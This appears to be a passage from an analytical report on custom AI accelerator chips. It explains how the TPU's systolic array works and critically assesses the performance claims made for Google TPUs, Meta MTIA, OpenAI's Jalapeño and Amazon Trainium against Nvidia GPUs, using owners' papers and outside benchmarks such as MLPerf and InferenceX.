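A fast design is worth having only if the finished chip does better than the GPUs its owner could have bought. Google and Meta have tested their chips against GPUs on their own production models and published the results in engineering papers. Amazon has published specifications and comparisons with its earlier chips. The owners know their workloads better than any outsider, but they choose which chip to compare against and which results to publish.

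### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

The matrix unit of Google's first TPU is a systolic array. Jouppi and colleagues explain that reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic does. The array saves power by reading each number once and passing it from one multiplier to the next.

A grid of two by two cells is enough to show the method. Suppose the chip has to calculate

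$$\begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}23 & 34\\ 31 & 46\end{pmatrix}$$

where each row of the first matrix is one input and the second matrix holds the weights. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, arranged as in the matrix. The inputs then enter from the left. The 5 goes into the top row at step 1 and the 6 into the bottom row at step 2, and the second input, 7 and 8, follows one step behind. At every step, each cell multiplies the number arriving from the left by its own weight and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the input number to the right and the new sum down.

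| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The sums in bold leave the bottom row as finished results. The chip has done eight multiplications but read only four input numbers, because each number passed through two cells. It also never wrote an unfinished sum, such as the 10 in step 2, back to memory. Google's grid has 256 by 256 cells, so each input number is read once and used in 256 multiplications.

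On average, half the cells in this example are idle at any time, which matters little when hundreds of inputs follow one another. A matrix that fits the grid badly is a bigger problem. Google modelled a 512 by 512 grid and found that it would have slowed the chip slightly on average. For a matrix of 600 by 600 weights, the smaller grid needs nine passes and takes 18 microseconds. The larger grid needs four passes, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

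### The first TPU against the K80

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell server CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both in use in Google's data centres in 2015. All three ran six production programs that Google had chosen to represent its inference work.

| Measure | K80 against CPU | TPU against CPU | TPU against K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per die, all six programs counted equally | 1.1× | 14.5× | 13.2× |
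| Speed per die, weighted by Google's use | 1.9× | 29.2× | 15.3× |
| Performance per watt, whole server | 1.2–2.1× | 17–34× | 14–16× |
| Performance per watt, without the host CPU's power | 1.7–2.9× | 41–83× | 25–29× |

These averages cover a wide range. The TPU was 60 times as fast as the K80 on one program and no faster on another.

Much of the TPU's lead over the K80 on the most heavily used type of program depended on a time limit. The program's developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. The K80 could produce 36,465 answers a second in batches of 64, but that took 8.3 milliseconds. Meeting the limit required batches of 16, which cut its output to 13,461 answers a second, while the TPU produced 225,000, or 17 times as many. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, the K80 could have used the larger batches and the TPU would have reached 280,000, less than eight times as many. Google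 was still right to apply the 7-millisecond limit, because it came from the developers of a real service.

The number format also favoured the TPU, which used 8-bit integers while the CPU results used floating-point numbers. Google had converted one program to 8-bit arithmetic on the CPU, and it ran about 3.5 times faster. If all six programs had gained as much, the TPU's 41–83-fold advantage in performance per watt would have been 12–24-fold. The K80's results are per die, and each K80 card has two dies, so the TPU's lead over a whole card was about half as large. Google had also switched off the K80's boost mode. On one program, boost mode made the K80 1.4 times faster but used 1.3 times the power.

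By the time the paper appeared in 2017, Nvidia had a newer GPU, the P40, which could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with the TPU's 92 trillion. Jouppi and colleagues left the P40 out because Google could not have bought one in early 2015. Excluding it was fair for judging Google's decision in 2015, but it gave readers in 2017 little help choosing between a TPU and a GPU.

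The energy figures are for busy servers, but Google's servers seldom run at full load. At 10% load, the TPU drew 88% of its full-load power on one program, compared with 66% for the K80 and 56% for the CPU. Google had left out many energy-saving features to finish the chip quickly.

Even with all these corrections, the TPU would probably still have outperformed the K80 by several times. Google had asked for a tenfold improvement in cost-performance over GPUs, but nobody outside the company can directly check whether the TPU achieved it, because Google kept its prices secret and used power as a proxy for cost.

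### Google's later papers

In 2021 Google's engineers drew ten lessons from their first three generations of TPUs in a paper on TPUv4i, an inference chip. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) quotes the list. Several lessons revise choices behind the first TPU. Some inference programs turned out to need floating-point arithmetic, so a chip with only 8-bit integers could not run them. The engineers also advised minimizing a chip's lifetime cost instead of its purchase price.

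Another lesson was that models' need for memory and arithmetic grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. If a chip takes two years to design and is then used for three, the models at the end of its life would need about 7.6 times as much of both as the models that existed when design began. A chip that exactly fits today's models will therefore be too small for most of its working life.

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth generation, which Google had used since 2020. On Google's production workloads it was 2.1 times as fast as the third generation and did 2.7 times as much work per watt. Part of the saving came from 128 megabytes of on-chip memory shared by the two cores, which cut power use by an average of 22%, according to conference slides by Jouppi and Swing (2023).

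Google compared TPU v4 with GPUs on MLPerf, a public set of benchmarks, rather than on its own models, which the chip was meant for. In systems of similar size, TPU v4 was 1.2–1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 and used 1.3–1.9 times less power. The A100 was a fair comparison in 2020, but Nvidia was already selling its successor, the H100, when the paper came out.

This lead is far smaller than the first TPU's 15-fold advantage, though the two tests differ in almost every way, including the programs used and the fact that the earlier one measured inference and the later one training. A likely reason is that Nvidia added its own matrix multipliers, called Tensor Cores, to its GPUs in 2017. The first TPU competed with a GPU without them, an advantage Anthropic's chip won't have.

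### Meta's 44% saving

*Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip, MTIA 2i, reduced total cost of ownership by an average of 44% compared with GPUs, for the recommendation models Meta had moved to it.

In the paper's results for nine production models, MTIA 2i delivered 1.33 to 2.1 times the GPU's performance for the same total cost. The average cost saving is about 39% if each model counts equally, so the 44% figure probably gives more weight to heavily used models or covers a somewhat different set.

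The saving must have come from cheaper hardware, not electricity. The chip's performance per watt was between 0.8 and 1.21 times the GPU's on the nine models, with an average just below 1, and it was lower than the GPU's on four of them. MTIA 2i is a small chip that uses cheap phone memory, and Meta puts 24 of them in a server that performs about as well as one with eight GPUs. Three MTIA chips and their share of the server must therefore cost much less than one GPU and its share.

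Small chips also waste less money than large GPUs when they are mostly idle, which matters because Meta keeps spare capacity for peaks in demand. Offline tests that replayed recorded traffic did not capture this benefit, and the gains in performance per cost and per watt were 5–90% larger in production than in those tests.

The weakest point of the comparison is that Coburn and colleagues never name the GPU. If Meta used an old model, the saving could be much smaller against a newer one. SemiAnalysis had already raised this problem with Meta's first MTIA chip, which it thought Meta had compared with GPUs from Nvidia's older Ampere generation. The paper also does not break down the total cost, so it is unclear whether the 44% accounts for the cost of designing the chip.

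### Fitting the models to the chip

One of Meta's five most important recommendation models initially had half the performance per total cost on MTIA 2i that it had on the GPU. After about eight months of work, it had 1.8 times the GPU's. Meta's researchers also kept improving the model during those months, and the arithmetic it needed for each item rose from 140 million operations to 940 million.

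The engineers mainly tried to keep intermediate results in the chip's 256 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, which delivers data 13 times as fast as off-chip memory. They merged operations so that fewer intermediate results existed at once. They also postponed the step that copies a user's data for each advertisement under consideration, which raised throughput by 17%. Combining two kinds of table lookup into one job reduced the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 99 to 86 milliseconds.

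In one case, Meta changed the model to suit the hardware. The researchers wanted to triple one set of inputs, but then the intermediate results would not have fit on the chip, and throughput would have fallen by 90%. The engineers rejected the change and found that adding two small layers improved the model's quality by a similar amount.

An outsider who tested MTIA 2i at the start of those eight months would have found it half as good as a GPU. The test would have been accurate, since Meta had originally optimised the model for GPUs. Early measurements of any new chip can therefore badly underestimate it, while later ones reflect extensive engineering work that only important models receive. Meta says it can't tune its many smaller models by hand and has built software to choose settings automatically.

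### Problems Meta found after the design was finished

Meta had chosen a cheap type of memory without built-in error correction and had put off deciding whether to add correction through the memory controller. In a sample of 1,700 servers, 24% had memory errors, usually on one card per server. Engineers then introduced errors deliberately and found that a single flipped bit could ruin a model's output. They considered protecting only the most sensitive data but turned on error correction for everything, which reduced throughput by 10–15%. The 44% saving includes this loss.

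In 2024 stress tests uncovered a deadlock in Meta's chip. The chip's control processor was waiting to read from the host computer's memory, the response was queued behind other data transfers, and those transfers were waiting for the control processor. About 1% of the servers under test lost contact with a chip, as did about 0.1% of production servers running certain models. Meta fixed the fault with new firmware that moved the data the processor needed from the host to the chip's own memory. Meta deployed 23 firmware releases that year, compared with one or two a year for GPUs from outside suppliers, and considers this speed an advantage of owning the chip.

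Some results were better than Meta expected. Tests on about 3,000 chips showed that Meta could raise the clock frequency from 1.1 to 1.35 gigahertz with almost no additional failures, which increased throughput by 5–20%. After six months in production, Meta also reduced the power it reserved for each rack by nearly 40%.

The chip also has features that Meta rarely uses. It can skip multiplications by zero, but doing so made the models less accurate. It can also work with 8-bit integers, though most of the models still use 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit hardware is twice as fast in principle, but converting numbers back and forth reduced the speedup to about 1.6 times for large layers, and the gain for a whole model was often only a few percent.

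MTIA 2i can't serve large language models well. Meta tried Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and found that the chip read prompts fast enough but could not produce a new token every 60 milliseconds. Each new token requires reading all the weights from external memory. At two bytes per weight, they occupy 14 gigabytes, and the memory delivers 204.8 gigabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 68 milliseconds.

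### Communication on the MTIA 300

Meta built its next chip, the MTIA 300, to train recommendation models. Hundreds of accelerators work on one model and repeatedly exchange results. On a GPU, the units that do the arithmetic also run these exchanges, which can slow the arithmetic by over 20%, according to Meta (2026). The MTIA 300 has 16 separate processors for communication, and Meta measured a slowdown of less than 0.5%.

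Meta also reports that total communication was 3.9 times faster on the chip than on an "equivalent GPU cluster", in a test using a production model with 150 billion parameters on 40 accelerators. Communication is only part of training, so if it took 30% of the GPUs' training time, this speed-up would shorten training by 22%. For the chip as a whole, ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports parity with GPUs at a competitive total cost, and a speed-up of more than 1.8 times in the forward and backward passes of training. The article consists of live notes from a talk and does not make clear how these two results fit together.

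Meta's announcement doesn't identify the GPU, but *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) names the H100 in a related comparison of communication speed. The MTIA 300 was clearly faster with 16 or more accelerators or with messages above 16 megabytes, but the H100 tended to be faster for small messages, which is a disadvantage for the MTIA 300 in language model decode. The H100 dates from 2022, and by August 2026 Nvidia was shipping a chip two generations newer.

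### Comparisons with a company's own previous chip

Google, Meta and Amazon mostly publish comparisons of their newest chips with their own earlier ones. When Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025, it said a full system had up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 system and almost four times the memory bandwidth. The new system has 144 chips and the old one has 64, so each chip is only about twice as fast. Amazon also reported three times the throughput per chip on an open model from OpenAI. This is better evidence than peak speed because it comes from running a real model, but the comparison was again with Trainium2.

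None of this reveals how Trainium3 compares with a GPU, since

$$\frac{\text{Trainium3}}{\text{GPU}}=\frac{\text{Trainium3}}{\text{Trainium2}}\times\frac{\text{Trainium2}}{\text{GPU}}$$

and Amazon's figures supply only the first factor. If a Trainium2 system had half the speed of a competing GPU system, a 4.4-fold improvement would put Trainium3 well ahead. If it had a fifth of the speed, Trainium3 would still be behind.

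The improvement in memory bandwidth of Meta's MTIA 400 looks very different depending on which chip it is compared with. ServeTheHome reports that its bandwidth, 9.4 terabytes a second, is 46 times that of the MTIA 200, the current name for MTIA 2i. The older chip used phone memory, while the new one uses HBM. The MTIA 400 has 2.8 times the bandwidth of the H100, which reaches 3.35 terabytes a second.

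Changes in number format can also inflate the improvement. Google rates a full system of its newest training chip, the TPU 8t, at 121 exaflops (121 billion billion operations a second) with 4-bit numbers, nearly three times the 42.5 exaflops of an Ironwood system with 8-bit numbers. If the 8t handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, as is usual, the improvement at the same precision is about 1.4-fold. Nvidia's specifications need similar care because, as StorageReview points out, its GPUs since the Ampere generation have had twice the rated speed for models in which half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern.

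Comparisons between an owner's new chip and its previous one can help a cloud customer who rents Trainium2 estimate the benefit of moving to Trainium3. Anthropic is such a customer, but to decide what performance its own chip has to beat, it would need to run Claude on Trainium3, TPUs and GPUs and compare the results.

### Where the gains come from

Designers who know the workload can devote a small area of the chip to something that matters greatly to one owner. Recommendation models made up about a quarter of Google's TPU work in 2022, and TPU v4 has special processors for their table lookups. These processors take up 5% of the die and make models that depend on such lookups 5–7 times faster. Meta similarly gave up some arithmetic capacity in the MTIA 300 for more memory and network bandwidth.

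Simple control made the first TPU smaller and more predictable. CPUs and GPUs have features that improve average speed but make response times vary. On the program with the 7-millisecond limit, the TPU reached 80% of its maximum throughput without exceeding the limit, while the K80 reached 37% of its own.

The benefit of lower precision depends on the models. With 8-bit integers, Google could fit 25 times as many multipliers on the TPU as the K80 had, and the chip still used less than half the power. Meta also built 8-bit hardware but gained little from it. A company has to test whether its models tolerate lower precision before relying on the higher speed.

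Fitting memory to the models worked well at both companies. Meta served over 95% of memory accesses for its models' main layers from on-chip memory, so it could use cheap memory off the chip. A frontier language model is far too large for that, and its owner can only choose which data to keep on the chip, as Google did when it sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the key-value cache.

### Why the owners' figures are hard to check

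No outside group can repeat the main tests because Google has never sold its first TPU, Meta uses its chips only internally, and both companies tested with confidential production models. Google's comparison of TPU v4 with the A100 is easier to check because it uses public benchmarks and Google rents out the chip. That comparison also showed the smallest speed advantage over a GPU, though outside scrutiny does not explain the whole difference.

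Owners also tend to publish when a chip has succeeded. Google described TPU v4 three years after deploying it, and Meta published its 44% figure when MTIA 2i was already serving billions of users. Meta has published no such paper on the advanced training chip it reportedly dropped. Its first MTIA chip is a partial exception. Meta (2023) compared that chip with another inference accelerator and a GPU on five recommendation models, and TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* described the results as mediocre, with good performance on smaller models and worse performance on larger ones.

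A further difficulty is that models change while engineers design the chip, so a good result may describe work the owner is about to abandon. Google has published how its use of TPUs changed, as a share of the chips in use:

| Type of model | 2016 (inference) | 2019 (both) | 2020 (inference) | 2022 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered networks and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
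| Recurrent networks, for speech and translation | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks, mostly for images | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | — | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns mix training with inference, which exaggerates or hides some of the change, but the rise of transformers is clear. TPU v4 ran them well, and one large language model averaged about 60% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed during training. Meta's MTIA 2i also ran types of recommendation model that researchers invented after its design was complete. To make this work, its engineers had to repurpose existing circuits, such as a lookup table built for mathematical functions, which they used to fetch data. The designers of both chips had left in some flexibility that the original workload didn't need but that later proved useful.

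## Benchmarks run or witnessed by outsiders

A chip's owner controls fewer of these choices in a shared benchmark, because everyone has to run the same published models. The two main benchmarks for AI accelerators are MLPerf, which an industry consortium organises, and InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis runs. In August 2026 OpenAI used InferenceX to test Jalapeño while SemiAnalysis watched. The results are the best evidence so far on whether a company's first chip for large language models can compete with Nvidia's GPUs.

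### What a benchmark fixes and what it leaves open

An inference benchmark specifies the model, the required accuracy, and the lengths of the prompts and answers. The accuracy requirement matters because rounding a model's weights to fewer bits makes the model faster but can make its answers worse.

Participants still write or choose their own software, which can matter as much as the chip. Nvidia made one of its systems run the model DeepSeek R1 up to 2.7 times faster in six months without changing the hardware, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. In the same round, the software company Red Hat scored 50% higher on one test with Nvidia's B200 than the best entry with the newer B300.

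Participants also choose how many chips to use. MLPerf's training benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Nvidia's newest GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 16 minutes with 256 chips and in about four with 1,024. The second run was about four times as fast because it used four times as many chips, so it adds almost no information about the GPU itself.

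Price is outside both benchmarks' rules. A figure for tokens per dollar combines a measured speed with somebody's estimate of what the hardware costs.

Inference results also depend on how many people a system serves at once. Larger batches produce more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. Engineers call this per-user speed *interactivity* and measure it in tokens per second. Each chip therefore has a curve of total throughput against interactivity, and its lead over another chip can be small at one end and very large at the other.

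### Who takes part

MLPerf belongs to MLCommons, a consortium with more than 130 members, and participants review one another's results. Few custom chips appear in its inference rounds. Only Nvidia, AMD and Intel supplied accelerators for the April 2026 round. Key Context found that Google, which helped found MLCommons, had last entered a TPU in the April 2025 round. The same three companies are the only chipmakers mentioned in HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a short account of the September round.

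Google has become more active in training benchmarks. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* covers a 2025 round in which Google entered its TPU in one test. In November 2026, Google (2026) published ten results, some on its Ironwood TPU and the rest on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia was still the only chipmaker with results on every training test.

InferenceX covers more of the custom chips. SemiAnalysis runs it continuously on more than 1,000 accelerators and publishes the code, settings and logs. Jalapeño appeared there in August 2026, Ironwood in September and Amazon's Trainium3 in November. Neither benchmark includes Meta's MTIA chips, so the only figures for them are Meta's own.

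SemiAnalysis is independent of the chipmakers but not disinterested. It sells research to companies that buy AI hardware, and it lists OpenAI among the benchmark's supporters.

InferenceX has two kinds of test. In the older one, each request is independent and has a fixed length, for example 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The newer one, AgentX, imitates coding agents, which call a model repeatedly during a task. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis recorded 393 of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and removed the content while keeping the pattern of repeated text. The benchmark replays these sessions, including the pauses while the agent used tools.

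The two tests put very different demands on a system. In AgentX runs with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. Most of the input repeats what the model has already read, so a system that keeps the key-value cache can avoid processing the repeated part again. Performance then depends heavily on where the system stores the cache and whether it sends each request to the chips that hold the part of the cache that request needs.

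### How Jalapeño works

OpenAI rates Jalapeño at 700 watts, half the rating of Nvidia's GB300. The chip has 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which delivers up to 15.4 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. A GB300 GPU gets 8 terabytes a second from its older memory. Per watt of rated power, Jalapeño has nearly four times the memory bandwidth, which decode mostly depends on. Its advantage in 4-bit arithmetic is smaller, about 1.8 times per watt.

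High bandwidth helps only if the cores can use it. In a GPU, a request for data passes through a complicated system of caches and connections before it reaches the right part of memory. The GPU hides this delay by working on something else, but with a small batch there may be nothing else to do. OpenAI divided Jalapeño's processor into 64 slices and gave each slice its own section of memory. If the software puts the weights and the key-value cache in the right sections, most reads are local and quick. A separate network combines the slices' results.

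This design makes careful programming more important because each core has to request data before it needs it (prefetching) and sits idle if the data comes late. TechInsights notes that the usual alternative, in which software schedules every transfer, is more predictable. OpenAI relies on Codex to find a good pattern for each calculation.

A rack holds 128 chips, each connected to the others at 600 gigabytes a second. OpenAI can join 16 racks into a group of 2,048 chips, with connections between racks running at 200 gigabytes a second per chip.

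OpenAI uses the same chips to read prompts and to produce answers. Amazon assigns the two phases to different chips in Trainium3SR, and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs also benefit when operators divide them into separate groups for each phase. Shan and colleagues attribute OpenAI's choice to the changing mix of requests. When users send longer prompts than expected, the chips reserved for answers are underused while prompts wait. OpenAI gives up some efficiency at any one mix to avoid this.

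### The results against Blackwell

OpenAI tested three open models with about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request. It compared Jalapeño with GB200 and GB300, two Nvidia Blackwell systems. In each cell of the table, Jalapeño's result comes first.

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Fastest speed for one user (tokens per second) | Shortest time for a full answer |
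|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9×) | 1,459 vs 535 (2.7×) | 1.03 vs 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7×) | 700 vs 169 (4.1×) | 1.65 vs 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5×) | 694 vs 182 (3.8×) | 1.56 vs 5.31 s |

The peak figures count both input and output tokens, and about eight in nine are input. They come from large batches, where arithmetic is usually the limit, and Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 to 1.7 times over GB300 is close to what the chips' ratings predict. Its larger lead in single-user speed is consistent with its high memory bandwidth and low latency.

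OpenAI also reports a much larger advantage on DeepSeek R1, where Jalapeño had 104 times GB300's throughput per kilowatt at 169 tokens per second per user. That was the fastest speed GB300 reached in the test, and a system usually reaches its top speed by serving very few users at once. Jalapeño could still run a large batch at that speed. The figure matters to a company that sells very fast answers, but the ratio at peak throughput is a better guide to the cost of ordinary service.

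OpenAI calculated power from the chips' official ratings, which leave out the host computers and the network. With those included, a Jalapeño system needs about 1,250 watts per chip, 1.8 times the chip's rating. Nvidia's systems have similar extra equipment, but it probably adds a smaller percentage to a 1,400-watt GPU. OpenAI's method may therefore favor Jalapeño, although the chip drew no more than 550 watts in these tests, which is below its rating.

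Shan and colleagues instead counted all the power a data centre takes from its utility, and Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost every setting.

### What SemiAnalysis could check

At OpenAI's invitation, SemiAnalysis analysts watched InferenceX runs on Jalapeño in the company's lab, but they did not test the chip independently. OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The analysts also confirmed that the models solved a set of school mathematics problems about as accurately on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips, but they did not run the full set of InferenceX tests. OpenAI is very unlikely to have invented results under these conditions, but it could choose which models and settings to show.

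The most important limitation is that the requests had a fixed length. Shan and colleagues call such a workload much easier to tune for, and they had seen no AgentX results for Jalapeño. A chip with fast memory could still do badly on AgentX if its software stores the key-value cache inefficiently or sends a request to the wrong chips. In one AgentX run on an Nvidia GB200 system, Quilici and colleagues found that a poor division of the cache cut its hit rate from a possible 96% to about 29%.

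The models tested were also no longer the most demanding available. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, while Nvidia and AMD had already published results for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. OpenAI says Jalapeño's lead was larger on OpenAI's own frontier models, but no outsider has reported seeing those tests.

All the results came from engineering samples of the first version, A0. Shipping chips may do better, since OpenAI expects the B0 revision to be more efficient and the software was improving within days. But tests of a few samples in a lab, with the chip's designers present, can't show how often thousands of chips will fail in a data centre.

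### Rubin is the fairer rival

Any good chip designed for 2026 should beat Blackwell. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, also uses HBM4 and was already starting to ship when OpenAI published its results. Shan and colleagues therefore call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". In their analysis of Nvidia's launch figures, Rubin delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200.

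SemiAnalysis compared Jalapeño with results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published for Rubin in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, and the two were almost equal in output tokens per dollar. Nvidia had not let SemiAnalysis test Rubin and publish the results, as OpenAI had with Jalapeño, so both sides of the comparison use figures from companies with an interest in the outcome. Broadcom's lower margin accounts for part of Jalapeño's low cost.

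Rubin's results used *speculative decoding*, and Jalapeño's did not. In this method, a small and fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses together. The main model has to read its weights from memory only once for the whole group, and it keeps the guesses up to the first mistake. If it accepts each guess with probability $a$, and the draft contains $k$ tokens, one pass produces on average

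$$1+a+a^2+\dots+a^k=\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens, including one that the main model supplies itself. With three guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is 2.95 tokens instead of one. Some models have the draft built in, which engineers call multi-token prediction.

Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding cuts the cost of tokens by a factor of three to five. If Jalapeño gained even threefold, its tokens would cost about a third as much as Rubin's did in July. A threefold gain is probably too optimistic for large batches, because checking the draft model's guesses uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, and Jalapeño has less of it to spare than GB300. Jalapeño can perform about 870 4-bit operations for each byte it can read, compared with about 1,900 on GB300. The draft model also takes time to run.

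Rubin's software has improved since July too, though its lead over GB300 varies widely between tests. Rubin led by a factor of about two in the September MLPerf round. Nvidia has a provisional lead of more than ten times per watt in MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark for agents. Nvidia has also measured a lead of up to 30 times on AgentX, but SemiAnalysis had yet to review that result.

| Test | Model and setting | Rubin's lead over GB300 |
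|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference v6.1 | Systems compared on speed | 1.95× |
| MLPerf Endpoints (provisional) | Kimi K3, at least 50 tokens per second per user | About 11× per watt |
| AgentX (Nvidia's measurement) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 160 tokens per second per user | Up to 30× per megawatt |

The Endpoints entry shows how such large ratios arise. While keeping speeds above 50 tokens per second per user, GB300 handled 48 requests at once on 48 GPUs, and Rubin handled 1,024 on 32. Like OpenAI's 104-fold figure, these ratios partly reflect how close the older system was to its speed limit. They also mean that Jalapeño's near tie with Rubin in August, on a different kind of work, can't be assumed to hold for agents.

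### TPU and Trainium on InferenceX

SemiAnalysis published its first results for Ironwood on 7 September. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, which are Blackwell GPUs in smaller servers. All three ran the open model Qwen3.5 with 8-bit numbers, fixed-length requests and no speculative decoding. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on B200 and $0.28 on B300.

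Most of that advantage comes from price. Nvidia's GPUs were faster per chip over most of the curve. Ironwood did best at 20 tokens per second per user, where it processed 5% more tokens than B200 and 50% more per dollar. SemiAnalysis must therefore have assumed that a B200 costs about 1.4 times as much per hour. At that setting, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, compared with 3.8 seconds on B200.

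The comparison left out two of Nvidia's strengths. Nvidia's GPUs kept their lead when they used 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood has no hardware for, though with some loss of quality. GB300 systems that handled prompts and answers on separate GPUs also did about 30% better per dollar in the middle of the range, because Google had not yet optimised that method in the software it offers customers.

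Two months later, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reported results for agents, from AgentX runs on four open models, some of which outside software companies had prepared. On GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X. On Qwen3.5 it beat GB300 at every speed when both used 8-bit numbers, and roughly matched it when GB300 used 4-bit ones. It was competitive with GB300 on the other two models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

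Nvidia responded with a newly tuned entry for GB300. At first it was 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood over most of the curve, though SemiAnalysis thought further tuning could give Nvidia a slight lead with 4-bit numbers. The ranking may change from month to month, but the results are good evidence that TPUs can work well outside Google.

Trainium3 followed on 27 November. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) report in *AWS Challenger* that it matches or beats GB300 in the cost of generating tokens, and they credit both the chip's design and Amazon's cheap supply chain. Amazon's own launch figures did not include a comparison with a GPU. However, the GPUs in these TPU and Trainium comparisons are a generation behind Rubin, and no outside test has yet compared Google's or Amazon's newer chips with Rubin.

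### Can a first chip compete?

Shan and colleagues write that first-generation chips are generally not competitive, and the early histories of MTIA and Trainium support this claim. Google's first TPU did beat GPUs, but those GPUs had no matrix multipliers.

Jalapeño is good evidence that the rule has exceptions. It beat Blackwell on models from three developers, by enough that modest errors in OpenAI's method would not reverse the result. The evidence that it can compete with Rubin is weaker because it depends on July figures, SemiAnalysis's cost estimates and a single kind of request. OpenAI's description of Jalapeño as industry-leading is therefore well supported for efficiency on short, separate requests, but not yet settled for agents.

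The outside tests broadly support the owners' claim that custom chips can save money, but the measured advantages are smaller than the most striking claims suggest. Ironwood's advantage comes mainly from its price, whereas Jalapeño was faster and more efficient as well as cheap to buy.

AgentX is more relevant to Anthropic than the test OpenAI used because it consists of recorded Claude Code sessions. A chip that did well with 8,000-token prompts could still suit Anthropic poorly if it handled long, repeated context badly. Anthropic can reduce that risk by designing for its own traffic from the start, and it can measure that traffic in far more detail than SemiAnalysis could with 393 sessions.

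## Reports from developers who run models on custom chips

For a benchmark, engineers tune a handful of models and publish the result, but a developer with customers has to keep many models working on a chip for months and change the software while people are using it. Anthropic is the best-documented example of such a developer, because it runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and GPUs and has publicly explained the problems it had.

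### Anthropic's work with Amazon

Anthropic's researchers first tried Trainium soon after the company was founded in 2021, when Annapurna, Amazon's chip team, gave them a first-generation chip for a weekend. By the end of it, one of them had found a flaw that was slowing the chip down. The flaw was in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into the chip's instructions. Gadi Hutt, a director at Annapurna, told this story to the news site Semafor as a compliment to Anthropic, but it also suggests that the early software had faults a skilled outsider could find in two days.

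Anthropic's engineers also work below the compiler. Every chip has an instruction set, the list of basic commands its circuits carry out, and programmers who know it can often write faster kernels than a compiler would produce. Nvidia tries to keep its instruction set hidden, so Anthropic hired people who could reverse engineer it. Amazon agreed to open Trainium's instruction set, and Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, called this a key benefit of moving to Trainium2. Brown also told Semafor about a learning curve and the "huge cost", mostly upfront, of designing for more than one chip.

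A single Trainium2 chip was less powerful than Nvidia's latest, and Amazon relied on the size of Project Rainier, which spreads one cluster over several buildings. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* reported that Anthropic was soon training and serving Claude on it. In October 2026, *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reported that Anthropic was using Trainium2 and Trainium3 for production inference and for reinforcement learning rollouts, in which a model produces many answers for scoring during training. Rollouts are a form of inference, so it is unclear how much of the rest of Claude's training runs on Trainium, although Anthropic (2026) called Amazon its primary training partner in April 2026.

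Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the time Brown spoke, so Brown was unlikely to criticise its Trainium chips in public. Two people told Semafor that Anthropic's agreement to use the chips was separate from the investment. Anthropic's continued use of Trainium is better evidence of the chips' quality than its praise, since slow or unreliable chips would raise the cost of every answer it sells. However, its contracts also commit it to the capacity.

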